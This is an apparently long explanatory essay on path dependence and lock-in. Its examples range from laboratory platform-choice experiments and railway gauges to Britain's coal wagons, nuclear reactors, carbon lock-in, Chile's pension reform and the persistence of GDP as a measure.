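The timing of an announcement can decide which standard prevails. If the new standard comes as a surprise when 25 people have bought the old one, later buyers have no reason to choose it. If its maker announces it early, and people start to wait for it when only 15 have bought the old one, the switch can go ahead, but at a total loss of 85. If they start to wait when only five have bought the old one, the switch brings a total gain of 95. The supplier of the old standard can prevent the switch by cutting its price until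 more than 20 people have bought, because the new standard will then remain unattractive after the discount ends. Farrell and Saloner found that early announcements and temporary price cuts can each decide the outcome, and that either can be good or bad for users as a whole.

### The search for lock-in in the laboratory

In theory, people can get stuck on an inferior platform, but theory alone cannot establish how often they will. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) looked for such cases in the laboratory. The title refers to the keyboard layout that Paul David made the standard example of lock-in.

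Each market in the experiment had four people, two of one type and two of another, who can be thought of as buyers and sellers. For the first five rounds, only one platform was open. For the next ten, each person could choose between that platform and a new one. In one game, everyone earned 7 per round if all four used the worse platform and 9 if all four used the better one. In another game, they earned 8 on the worse platform and 9 on the better one. Anyone who was alone on a platform earned only 1 or 2.

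In sixty runs, the players "never got stuck on the inferior platform", even when it had a head start, according to the paper as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, concluded that the theory should probably be abandoned, although he thought that people could get stuck with an inefficient language. A follow-up paper, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), found that markets also tipped to the more efficient platform when the two platforms differed mainly in quality, even where theory allowed both to survive.

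The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) disagreed with Cowen, arguing that the experiment did not really have increasing returns in David's sense, so nobody should have expected the players to get stuck. The payoffs partly support him. A buyer and a seller who left the worse platform in the same round immediately earned as much as they had there, 7 in one game and 8 in the other, so they could try the better platform without losing anything. In the threshold example, by contrast, even if half the users move together, they get only 17 each, compared with 20 before.

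Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Norway with 108 students. Forty-eight played the original games, and almost all of their markets again settled on the better platform. The other 60 played games with one payoff changed. A player who was the only one of their type on the worse platform, with both players of the other type, now got 11 more, like a seller with all the buyers to himself.

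Coordination collapsed after this change. In one of the games, the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent for all of the last ten rounds. The change should not have mattered much, because it did not alter which choice was best given what the others chose, and such a windfall could not last if everyone played sensibly. Heggedal and Helland think players tended to repeat whatever had paid well in the past, so an occasional windfall drew them back to the worse platform.

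These players were not locked in, however, because they had not settled on a platform. In the last part of the experiment, 27 percent of them were still changing platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent in the original games.

Unlike Hossain and Morgan, Heggedal and Helland found that a head start for the worse platform made players less likely to choose the better one. Giving the worse platform the first five rounds to itself lowered a player's chance of choosing the better one by about 9 percentage points in the original games and 11 in the altered ones, though the first estimate is statistically weak. The worse platform's head start seems to be a handicap for the better platform that players in the original games usually overcame.

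### Getting a group out

Other experiments test how a group already in a bad position can get out of it. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper put people in groups of four, like the employees of a small firm. Each person chose how much effort to make. Effort was costly, and the bonus depended on whoever in the group did least. With a low bonus, most groups ended up making little effort, since nobody wanted to work hard and have one colleague spoil the result.

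Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus, and effort rose. To their surprise, a large increase worked no better than a small one. When they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached a high level of effort mostly stayed there.

Heggedal and colleagues are less hopeful about subsidies. They calculated what would happen in their two-player game if a government paid a prize to pairs who moved together, or compensated leaders whom nobody followed. With either subsidy, each unit of money increased the players' total payoffs by less than one unit, and the return fell as the subsidy grew. The two results are compatible because partners in the two-player game meet only once, so the government has to pay again for every new pair. In Brandts and Cooper's groups, the same people kept working together, and they no longer needed the extra money once they had seen each other make an effort. A standard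 whose users deal with each other repeatedly is more like Brandts and Cooper's groups.

A committed minority can also move a group without paying the others to switch. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli had ten online groups of 20 to 30 people play a naming game. Each round, paired players earned money if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The whole group switched when these people made up about a quarter of it, but the others kept the old name when the minority was smaller.

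The new name was no better than the old one, so the formula above would put the threshold at 50 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that players knew only what their own recent partners had said. Someone who happened to meet several of the committed people in a row might switch, and other players would then encounter the new name more often. It also helped that the committed people were working for the researchers and kept using the new name however often they failed to match.

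*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which people's preferences gradually turned against an established norm, but anyone who broke it paid a penalty for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept the norm after it had become harmful to them. This happened even when groups could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain.

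The share needed depends on what people lose by moving early, so a quarter is not a general rule. A group may never reach that share if everyone who could start is waiting for someone else.

### From four people to a market

Daniel Spulber argues that consumers generally manage to coordinate and that technology lock-in is therefore rare. He adds that network effects matter mainly in information technology, communications and some electronics, where firms have developed ways to connect their products. Hossain and Morgan's results fit this view, but their markets were unusually easy to leave. Every player was a quarter of the market and knew exactly what each platform paid. A player who chose badly lost one round's earnings and could switch in the next.

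Larger groups find it harder to switch together, even when the payoffs are the same. With the values from the threshold example, two movers in a group of four are enough to make the others follow. In a market of a million, 400,000 people have to move first, and most of them have never met. They could still move together if someone set a date for all of them, as the Swedish government did when it switched traffic to the right-hand side of the road in 1967.

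Small groups and quick feedback did not prevent coordination failure in Heggedal and Helland's altered markets, or in Brandts and Cooper's groups before the bonus went up. The cost of a failed attempt seems to matter at least as much as group size and the speed of feedback. That cost was a few coins in the laboratory, but a firm that moves to a new standard too early may have retrained its staff and bought machines it can't use for anything else.

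## Sunk infrastructure and complementary investments

Equipment can keep an old technology in use even when its owner doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. A railway follows what economists call the replacement rule when it keeps an obsolete locomotive because buying and running a new one would cost more than running the old one. The rule applies to any equipment.

Suppose a factory has a machine that costs 6 a year to run. A better model would cost 4 a year to run, plus 3 a year for its price and interest, spread over its life. Since that comes to 7 a year, the factory should keep the old machine, regardless of what it originally cost.

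When the old machine wears out, the factory has to buy something. If another machine of the old type would also cost 3 a year in capital, the comparison changes:

| | Old type costs per year | New type costs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine still works | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Old machine has worn out | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

Now the factory chooses the new type. It might have switched earlier if the old machine had become more expensive to run with age. If the running cost rose by 0.25 a year, it would reach 7 after four years. A new model that cost less than 3 a year to run would also justify switching immediately.

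Puffert considers this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it can't outlast the equipment. It isn't wasteful either, since scrapping a working machine would save 2 a year in running costs but cost 3 a year in new equipment.

### Why a gauge outlasts its track

Stephenson's gauge outlived his track and wagons, which the replacement rule alone cannot explain. The gauge lasted partly because each replacement had to fit the parts still in use. Economists call this dependence between parts technical interrelatedness.

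Suppose a railway's track and rolling stock each cost 100 and last 20 years, and the railway bought the rolling stock ten years after the track. A wider gauge would save 2 a year. When the track wears out, the railway could lay the wider gauge, but then it would have to replace its rolling stock ten years early. At 5 percent interest, bringing forward that purchase and all the later ones costs about 62. A saving of 2 a year forever is worth only 40 today, so the railway lays the old gauge again.

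Ten years later the rolling stock wears out. The track now has ten years left, and the calculation gives the same result. The railway can keep replacing everything it owns without ever changing its gauge. Only a saving of more than about 3.1 a year would justify the change. If the track and rolling stock wore out in the same year, and equipment for both gauges cost the same, any saving would justify it.

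A railway with neighbours has a further reason to stay, since a new gauge would cut its trains off from their lines. Paul David combined these causes in his articles of 1985 and 1987, where he gave three conditions for path dependence:

- technical interrelatedness between the parts of a system
- increasing returns to the use of a common technique
- quasi-irreversible investment, in equipment or skills that last a long time and that people cannot easily turn to another use

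Irreversible investment creates switching costs. Interrelatedness and increasing returns make gradual change impractical. They also make rapid change expensive, because many owners have to act together.

Interrelated choices can keep a practice in place even where there is little durable equipment. Farmers who use predatory insects to control pests depend on their neighbours, because pesticides drifting from nearby fields can make the method unworkable. According to research by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby, described by Puffert, farmers often don't switch from pesticides because it is hard to persuade every farmer in the area to do the same. New pests, or pests that resist the chemicals, have sometimes disrupted pesticide use.

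Railway builders nearly always copied the gauge of any existing line they had to connect with, even if their engineers preferred another. The engine builders' complaints of the late 1830s led to a wave of broader gauges. By the 1860s, other engineers wanted a narrower gauge, because the track could follow sharper curves and so needed fewer bridges and tunnels in rough country. Both the broader and the narrower gauges spread mainly to regions that had no railways yet.

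By the 1870s, six railway gauges were in wide use in North America. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) modelled neighbouring builders' choices to study how regions with a common gauge formed. He concluded that chance events, reinforced by positive feedback, determined both which gauge a region used and how far that gauge spread.

Regional rail networks with different gauges grew until they met. North American railways adopted a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic increased, and most of the remaining broad-gauge lines in the South converted in 1886. Conversion was harder where each network had grown large before anyone saw the value of connecting them. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges. Wherever railways settled on one gauge, it was one of the earliest gauges.

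Puffert thinks these breaks between gauges have cost far more than Stephenson's choice of width. He thinks they arose mainly because builders could not foresee how railway traffic would develop, and he does not regard them as a market failure.

### Britain's coal wagons

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of waste. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen called them "silly little bobtailed carriages" and argued that Britain kept them because its terminals, tracks and sidings suited them.

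Most of the wagons belonged to the businesses whose coal they carried. An Act of 1845 let traders keep running their own wagons but required railway companies' locomotives to pull every train, according to the website *Private Owner Wagon and Van Design*. In August 1918, collieries owned 368,988 coal wagons, coal merchants 141,020 and consumers 34,636, according to Hansard (1919), the British parliamentary record.

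The Samuel Commission, an official inquiry into the coal industry, reported on coal wagons in 1926. According to a question in Hansard (1927) that cited its findings, there were 57 types of wagon, with capacities from 8 to 20 tons, and about 10,000 private owners held 69 percent of the wagons. Freight charges could fall by 10 percent if every wagon held 20 tons. Putting all the private wagons under one owner would save nine million engine hours a year.

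Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, attributes the survival of the small wagons to this divided ownership and to the durable equipment that went with them. Puffert reports Scott's estimates that if the railways had replaced the wagons and associated infrastructure, and taken control of the new wagons, their operating costs would have fallen by about 56 percent and the return to society would have been about 24 percent.

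The railways could not expect to earn that much. They would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old wagons. Old rules also obliged them either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay the owners high compensation. These rules dated from a period when private ownership of wagons had suited both railways and collieries, and the government had wanted to protect wagon owners from exploitation.

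Having to compensate the owners of old wagons can make a project unattractive to a railway even when the project benefits the country. Suppose new wagons and sidings cost 100 and save 24 a year, a return of 24 percent. If the railway also has to pay the owners 140, it spends 240 to save the same 24, a return of only 10 percent. The country's return is still 24 percent, because the 140 only moves from the railway to the owners, but the railway decides whether to go ahead.

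The railways replaced old wagons as they wore out, but usually with ones that were only slightly larger. In 1926, their own stock of mineral wagons holding less than 12 tons fell by 3,854, while the number of 12-ton wagons rose by 4,905 and the number holding 20 tons or more rose by 110, according to an answer in Hansard (1927). The railways already had about 22,000 of these largest wagons, so they had designs to build from, but a 12-ton wagon presumably fitted into the existing system more easily.

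Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, argued that the small wagons had been a reasonable choice. They may have raised the railways' costs, but they reduced the need for expensive road delivery and let coal users take small quantities as needed. Scott replied in *The Efficiency of Britain's "Silly Little Bobtailed" Coal Wagons* (1999) with evidence that few users benefited from small deliveries and that the wagons were in poor condition, with antiquated brakes and lubrication. Van Vleck defended her position in *In Defense (Again) of "Silly Little Bobtailed" Coal Wagons* (1999).

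Puffert attributes much of the difference between Van Vleck's and Scott's estimates to what each held fixed. Van Vleck assumed that wagon ownership and regulations would stay the same, whereas Scott included the gains from changing them. The small wagon may therefore have been a reasonable choice for a railway manager in the 1920s who had to work within rules that served the country poorly.

Wartime experience supports Scott's argument about ownership. The government requisitioned most private wagons in 1939, and the railways ran them in a common pool with their own. By September 1941, the pool held 577,957 requisitioned wagons, according to Hansard (1941). The transport minister said in Hansard (1946) that pooling had brought "substantial operating economies", although it had not made the wagons any larger. He was defending his own department's policy, however, and gave no figure for the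 savings.

Puffert says that a remedy to the wagon problem followed quickly after the railways were nationalised in 1948, though in some respects it was slow. The Ministry of Transport had ordered 50,000 new steel wagons by May 1947, but these held only 16 tons. An MP wanted hopper wagons, which empty through the bottom, like those in the United States. The minister replied that merchants still unloaded much of their coal in station yards directly onto road vehicles, so the flat-bottomed type had to stay (Hansard, 1947). This partly supports Van Vleck, since local delivery limited the choice of wagon. It doesn't show that the older wagons had to be as small as they were, because merchants could evidently unload 16-ton ones.

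The state also bought 544,000 wagons for £43 million, most of them more than 40 years old, according to *Background factors* on the railway history site Steamindex. About 27 percent were still in use ten years later. British Railways was still adding to its 16-ton fleet in 1955, the date of an example in the Science Museum Group's collection (*16-ton mineral wagon*).

Larger hopper trains became practical for power stations when planners could design both ends of the journey around them. In 1966 Cockenzie in Scotland became the first power station to receive coal from trains that loaded and unloaded while moving. According to an estimate at the time, the 80 hopper wagons it needed would replace up to 1,500 conventional ones.

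Puffert is unsure whether the coal wagons were a remediable inefficiency, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law and the ownership sooner. The government seems to have made little attempt to find out that cost. An Act of 1919 had given it the power to buy private wagons, but in 1937 the transport minister said that it was not considering any plan to help the railways acquire them (Hansard, 1937). The wartime requisition shows that the government could put the wagons under common control when it wanted to, though owners would have resisted more strongly in peacetime.

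Fragmented ownership had a similar effect in British mines. Scott (2006) found that divided ownership of mineral rights prevented mines from concentrating their workings, so they kept using slow haulage equipment (*Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies*).

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Yet a country could build a different type of reactor each time, because one power station does not have to be compatible with another in the way that a wagon has to fit the track.

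Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed the dominance of light-water reactors to early adoption and learning. The design came from submarine reactors. In Cowan's account, as Puffert summarizes it, governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War because they cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. The experience engineers then gained with light water made it the rational choice for the next power station. Cowan argued that other designs might have turned out better with as much development.

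Much of the complementary investment in a reactor design is knowledge. An engineer who has spent twenty years improving one design can use only some of that experience on another. A design can therefore remain in use after every early power station that used it has closed, just as a railway gauge can outlast every early wagon.

The strongest evidence against Cowan is that light-water reactors had a serious rival. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, describe a 15-year British and French effort to make gas-cooled, graphite-core reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. France sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered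 one.

If two governments could not establish the alternative in 15 years, light-water reactors may have won because they were cheaper or easier to sell. Cowan's supporters can answer that the British and French programmes never gained as much experience as the American one. That answer would be more convincing with figures for how much experience each design had and how much each further reactor reduced costs, because without these figures learning could explain the victory of either design.

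Learning did not eliminate every competitor, either. Canada's heavy-water reactor, which uses water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, survived.

Cowan's claim that another design could have been better is as hard to test as the similar claim about electric cars. The case is good evidence that early military work gave light-water reactors an advantage, but much weaker evidence that the world chose an inferior design.

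### Carbon lock-in

In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together and reinforced each other. The equipment alone can commit a country to decades of emissions. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 25 years left will emit another 100 million tonnes if it keeps running at the same rate.

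*Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure Jeopardize 1.5 °C Climate Target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimated that the power plants, factories, vehicles and other fossil-fuel equipment existing in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if their owners operated them as they had in the past. Power plants then planned or under construction would add about 188 billion tonnes. In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a similar figure for existing equipment, 660 billion tonnes.

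By comparison, Tong and colleagues cited a remaining budget of 420 to 580 billion tonnes for a 50 to 66 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Their own estimate ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the equipment lasted and how heavily its owners used it. The effect of lifetime is easy to see for the coal plant above, if it is now 15 years old:

| Plant closes at age | Years left | Future emissions (million tonnes) |
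|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 60 |
| 40 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 | 35 | 140 |

These emissions will happen if owners follow their usual practice, but they are not physically inevitable. An owner who applies the replacement rule will keep a plant that costs 6 a year to run if a clean one costs 7 a year in total. But if the old plant also does 2 a year of damage to other people, its full cost is 8, and society would be better off replacing it. A carbon tax of more than 1 a year on the old plant would make it cheaper for the owner to replace it before it wore out.

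A country can also replace its coal plants one at a time, because wind farms can feed the same grid, although it may need storage or backup as the share of wind grows. Petrol cars and filling stations depend on each other more closely. Drivers want chargers before they buy electric cars, and charging companies want customers before they build chargers. This interdependence could keep the system of petrol cars and filling stations in use for much longer than any one car lasts.

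### Specific and reusable capital

How hard a system is to change depends on how much of the investment in it would lose its value, and the total amount invested is a poor guide to this. Capital that is useful only with the present choice helps to keep that choice in place, unlike capital that would work equally well with a rival.

The factory at the beginning shows the difference. Its old machine costs 6 a year to run, while a new one would cost 7 a year in all, including 3 for capital. If another firm would rent the old machine for 2 a year, keeping it costs the factory 8, including the lost rent, so the factory should switch. It should also switch if reusing parts of the old machine would cut the new machine's capital cost to 1 a year, because the new machine would then cost only 5.

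Most systems contain some capital that can be reused after a change and some that cannot. A railway's embankments and stations may serve a slightly wider gauge with little alteration, but its wheels will not fit the new track. When a coal plant closes, its boiler is worth little more than scrap, but its grid connection can carry power from whatever replaces it. If two railways each had equipment worth 100, one that could reuse 90 of it after a change would lose 10, while one that could reuse 20 would lose 80.

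Whether capital is specific also depends on what would replace the current arrangement. A teacher who has spent years preparing pupils for a written mathematics exam can use most of that skill if the ministry changes the questions, but less of it if the ministry replaces the exam with a year-long project. The classrooms can be used for either. A data centre can usually run a corrected AI model as well as a faulty one, so a large investment in data centres does not by itself keep a bad target in place. Software, contracts and staff training that work only with that target could keep it there, even if they cost far less.

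## How institutions reinforce themselves

Pension laws and official statistics need little equipment, yet many last longer than most machines. The economic historian Douglass North offered an explanation in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) by extending Arthur's account of technologies to institutions, the rules people follow in dealing with each other.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reports North's view that all four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns apply to institutions. For example, a system of commercial courts is expensive to set up, lawyers learn its procedures, firms trade more easily when they use the same courts, and people sign long contracts if they expect the courts to last. North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions fit together. People acquire whatever skills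 the existing rules reward, even skills in piracy. North used this to explain why poor countries do not quickly catch up by copying rich ones. A country can copy another's company law in a year, but its judges, firms and banks will still have the skills that suited the old rules.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology could pay people to adopt it early and charge later users. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a system of property law and collect fees from the people it makes richer. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy also depends on secure property and working capital markets, which are themselves institutions that somebody had to establish.

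### Why politics is more prone to it

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to reverse. Each of his reasons leads to the next, as an example shows. Suppose a law distributes school funding by exam results, and after some years it becomes clear that the exam mostly rewards drilling.

People who want to change the law have to organize first. Every parent would benefit from a better exam, including those who did nothing to get it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A bill either passes or fails, so few will join a campaign they expect to lose. The schools that do well under the law may already have an association. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before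 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. But all of these groups had succeeded, and their members may have stayed because they liked what they got.

The law binds everyone, so a school cannot opt out of the funding rules the way a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop. Even schools that opposed the exam will hire teachers and buy textbooks to suit it, so they too will lose something if the government abolishes it.

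The law also changes who has power. Schools that receive more money can use some of it to influence the next law. Pierson considers this a separate source of positive feedback, which Arthur and North did not discuss. People in authority can rewrite the rules to increase their authority, so a small initial advantage may grow until opponents expect to lose and stop trying.

It may also take a long time to establish that the law is failing. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but politics has no signal as clear as a price. If school leavers struggle to find work, the cause may be the exam, the economy or the teaching. There is also no rival ministry that could take over the pupils. Pierson adds that people tend to absorb information that fits their existing view of politics and filter out the rest.

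Even a minister who sees the problem may have little reason to act before an election. Suppose a reform costs 10 now and 10 next year, then saves 4 every year after that. At 5 percent interest, it is worth about 57 to the country, but a minister who counts only those first two years sees a loss of 20. In 1981, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the American state pension, because they would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

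Finally, politicians may deliberately make a law hard to repeal. They expect their rivals to take office one day, and the political scientist Terry Moe argued that they often protect an agency from those rivals by making it hard for anyone, including themselves, to control. Governments also limit their own powers to gain trust. A monarch who gives parliament control over taxes can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, so they have more reason to invest. Such a promise is valuable partly because it is hard to undo.

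Pierson acknowledges that governments have one advantage over markets, because they can order everyone to switch at once. His example is Britain's shift to metric units, where switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to do it together. An order helps less when switching is expensive, because someone still has to pay for it.

Pierson gives good theoretical reasons to expect that political arrangements get locked in more often than commercial ones, but he does not count how often either does.

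### Paying for two pensions at once

Pensions show how much switching can cost. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, while in a funded system workers save for their own retirement.

Suppose every generation is the same size and needs a pension of 100, and savings double between a person's working life and retirement. (Over 30 years, this requires a return of about 2.3 percent a year above inflation.) Under pay-as-you-go, each generation pays 100 and later receives 100. In a funded system, it would need to save only 50 to receive 100.

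When a country switches to pensions funded by workers' own savings, the current workers have to save 50 for themselves and also pay 100 to retirees, who have no savings to live on because they spent their working lives paying for their parents' pensions. If savings earned nothing, the workers would have to pay 200 in total, instead of the 100 they would pay without the switch.

| | Pays for others | Saves for itself | Total |
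|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go continues: every generation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Switch paid for by taxes: workers at the time | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Switch paid for by taxes: later generations | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Switch with permanent borrowing: every generation | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The last row shows what happens if the government protects the first workers by borrowing 50. By the next generation, the debt has doubled to 100. The government taxes those workers 50, borrows the other 50, and repeats this forever, so everyone pays the same as before. Later generations gain only if earlier ones pay extra. For example, if the first two generations each pay 110 in total, the third pays 90 and all later ones pay 50.

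At this interest rate, the later gains are worth exactly as much as the earlier losses. In this simple model, switching only moves money from earlier generations to later ones, so pay-as-you-go is not a remediable inefficiency. The extra payment offsets the 100 that the first pensioners received without having paid anything in. This makes pay-as-you-go much easier to start than to leave. A real switch could still bring an overall gain if it also corrected other faults, such as rules that discourage people from working.

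Chile switched away from pay-as-you-go pensions in 1981. According to *The Chilean Pension Reform* (Edwards, 1998), the country's pension system of the 1920s was meant to build up reserves. Officials managed the reserves badly while benefits grew, and by the 1970s it was in effect an insolvent pay-as-you-go system. The number of contributors per pensioner fell from 12 in 1955 to 2.5 in 1979. The system had more than a hundred sets of retirement rules, which let some people retire on a high pension at 42 while manual workers had to wait until 65.

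The military government replaced this system with individual accounts run by private companies. Existing workers had five years to choose whether to move, and people who started work after 1982 had to join the new system. Moving raised take-home pay by 11 percent on average, and more than a million workers, 36 percent of everyone employed, had moved by the end of 1982. The old system lost their contributions but still had to pay its pensioners.

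The government also owed workers who moved for their past contributions, so it gave them "recognition bonds" that matured when they retired. Edwards calculates that a 45-year-old woman who had earned $6,000 a year and contributed for 25 years would have received a bond for $40,896. At 4 percent interest above inflation, it would be worth almost $74,000 when she retired at 60.

Melguizo, Muñoz and colleagues (2009), in *Pension reform and fiscal policy*, give the Chilean Budget Office's figures for both costs, as a percentage of GDP (leaving out the armed forces):

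| Year | Old system's deficit | Recognition bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 1984 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 1990 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2008 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The cost was around 4 percent of GDP a year, which over 25 years adds up to about one year's output. The switch did not cause all of this spending, because the state was already contributing 4 percent of GDP to the old system in 1971. The recession of 1982–83 also shrank GDP, which made the early percentages look larger. Much of the money went on pensions that Chile had already promised, and the switch took away the contributions that would have helped to pay for them.

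Chile was unusually well placed to bear the cost because its government had brought the budget into surplus before the reform and did not have to face voters. Even so, opposition delayed the plan for almost a year. Teachers, health workers and other public employees looked for allies among senior officers, and the armed forces kept their own pension scheme, an option no other group had. That scheme's deficit was still 1.3 percent of GDP in 2008.

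Melguizo and colleagues think that the benefits of the reform far exceeded its transition cost, although three of the four worked for BBVA, a bank with a pension business. Other governments have found the cost harder to manage. Nicaragua passed a similar reform but suspended it indefinitely because the transition was too expensive. Mexico switched in 1997 and let existing workers choose the old or new pension, whichever turned out to be better for them. Melguizo and colleagues cite an estimate that the transition created obligations worth 56 percent of GDP.

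### How a statistic gathers support

Official measures can gather support in similar ways. Gross domestic product, the value of the final goods and services that a country produces, was designed to track the scale of economic activity. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes how it gradually became a proxy for how well a society is doing. Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national income accounting, warned that one can infer very little about a nation's welfare from its income. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi called for a shift towards measuring well-being, but GDP is still the main number that governments, investors and journalists use to compare countries.

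GDP is hard to replace partly because countries calculate it according to an international standard, the System of National Accounts. A country that used a different measure could not easily compare itself with others, which is a network effect. GDP also has decades of past data, so economists can compare a recession with earlier ones. A new measure would have no such history unless statisticians reconstructed it. Statistical offices and finance ministries have trained their staff to produce and forecast GDP, and only some of those skills would carry over to a measure of social trust, for example.

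Laws and treaties also refer to GDP. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, European Union governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP and their debts below 60 percent. Replacing these limits requires every member state to agree, and some would lose from almost any replacement. Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000 and a deficit of 28, or 2.8 percent. If a new measure of output came to 900, the same deficit would be 3.1 percent, and the country would be in breach without spending more. The EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024 but kept both limits.

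The UN Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025 at the request of member states. Its report, published a year later, proposes 31 indicators on subjects such as health, inequality, trust and the environment. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for which many countries already collect data. The group calls GDP indispensable as a measure of economic activity and wants governments to use these indicators alongside it when they plan and budget.

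No binding rule appears to have changed as a result. According to a UN timeline (2026), more than 160 submissions contributed to a paper on the main elements of a possible agreement, which went to member states in September. On 10 November, the diplomats leading the process announced another round of consultations, with negotiations on a General Assembly resolution still to come. Such a resolution would not by itself oblige governments to use the indicators.

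Some countries have moved ahead anyway. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being through the Treasury's guide to assessing public spending, and it revised them after the pandemic to pay more attention to inequality. Revising the indicators was probably easier because no treaty depended on them.

Governments also disagree about whether there should be a single headline number, a few, or none. This matters because a budget rule can easily refer to one number, but not to 31 that move in different directions. People consulted by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default.

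### Change without repeal

Pierson's account suggests that institutions go through long periods of stability, interrupted by rare moments when everything is open to change. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), argued instead that institutions can change profoundly through many small steps, without a crisis and often without anyone repealing the original rules. The ways they described include layering, drift and conversion.

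In layering, people add new rules to the old ones. Chile's private pension accounts left many people with small pensions, because they had worked informally or spent years out of work. The state guaranteed a minimum pension, but only to people who had contributed for 20 years. Melguizo and colleagues report one projection that over 40 percent of members would have pensions below the minimum, and that only 20 to 30 percent of those members would qualify for the guarantee. In 2008 the government kept the private accounts and added a pension paid from taxes. According to the International Monetary Fund, this pension now goes to 90 percent of the eligible population and costs about 2.2 percent of GDP.

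Drift happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. Some pensions in Chile's old system did not rise automatically with prices. Inflation and mismanagement cut the average manual worker's pension by 41 percent between 1962 and 1980, according to Edwards, and nobody had to vote for a cut of that size.

In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose. Using GDP to measure social progress is close to this, since GDP was designed for something else. Statisticians have also changed the definition of GDP. In 2008 they revised the international standard to count research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP in many countries. The EU's deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP then allowed slightly more borrowing, although nobody had amended the treaty.

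Mahoney and Thelen thought the kind of change depends on how easily defenders can block reform and how much freedom people have in applying the rules. Layering is more likely when defenders are strong and the rules are strict, because reformers can add to an institution that they cannot remove. Conversion is more likely when defenders are weak and the rules leave room for interpretation. Drift is more likely when defenders are strong but the rules are loosely applied, because reformers may be unable to update them.

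Layering, or adding new parts to an institution without replacing the old ones, seriously challenges the idea that a locked-in institution stays as it is. It is weaker evidence against the claim that an institution's core is hard to replace, since reformers often add to an institution because replacing it is too difficult. Chile's 2008 pension reform, for example, left the private accounts in place. An addition can even protect the original institution by fixing its worst fault, though it can also grow until it matters more than the original.

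### Telling self-reinforcement from usefulness

An institution may also last because it still does its job, so its age alone does not show that it is locked in. But Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it serves a useful purpose, since it may have begun by accident or for reasons that no longer apply.

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, set a stricter test for path dependence in organizations. People must have had a real choice at the beginning, and a specific self-reinforcing process must then have narrowed their options. They distinguish this from other causes of persistence, such as habits that an organization keeps from its founding. They add that a path usually helps the organization at first and becomes harmful only when circumstances change. Kodak and Polaroid, for example, had skills that served them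 well until photography became digital.

Before circumstances change, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because both predict that people will keep what they have. They make different predictions in other situations:

| Situation | If the institution is still useful | If it reinforces itself |
|---|---|---|
| A place starts with nothing in place | It usually chooses the same thing | It often chooses something else |
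| The original reason disappears | Use declines | Use continues |
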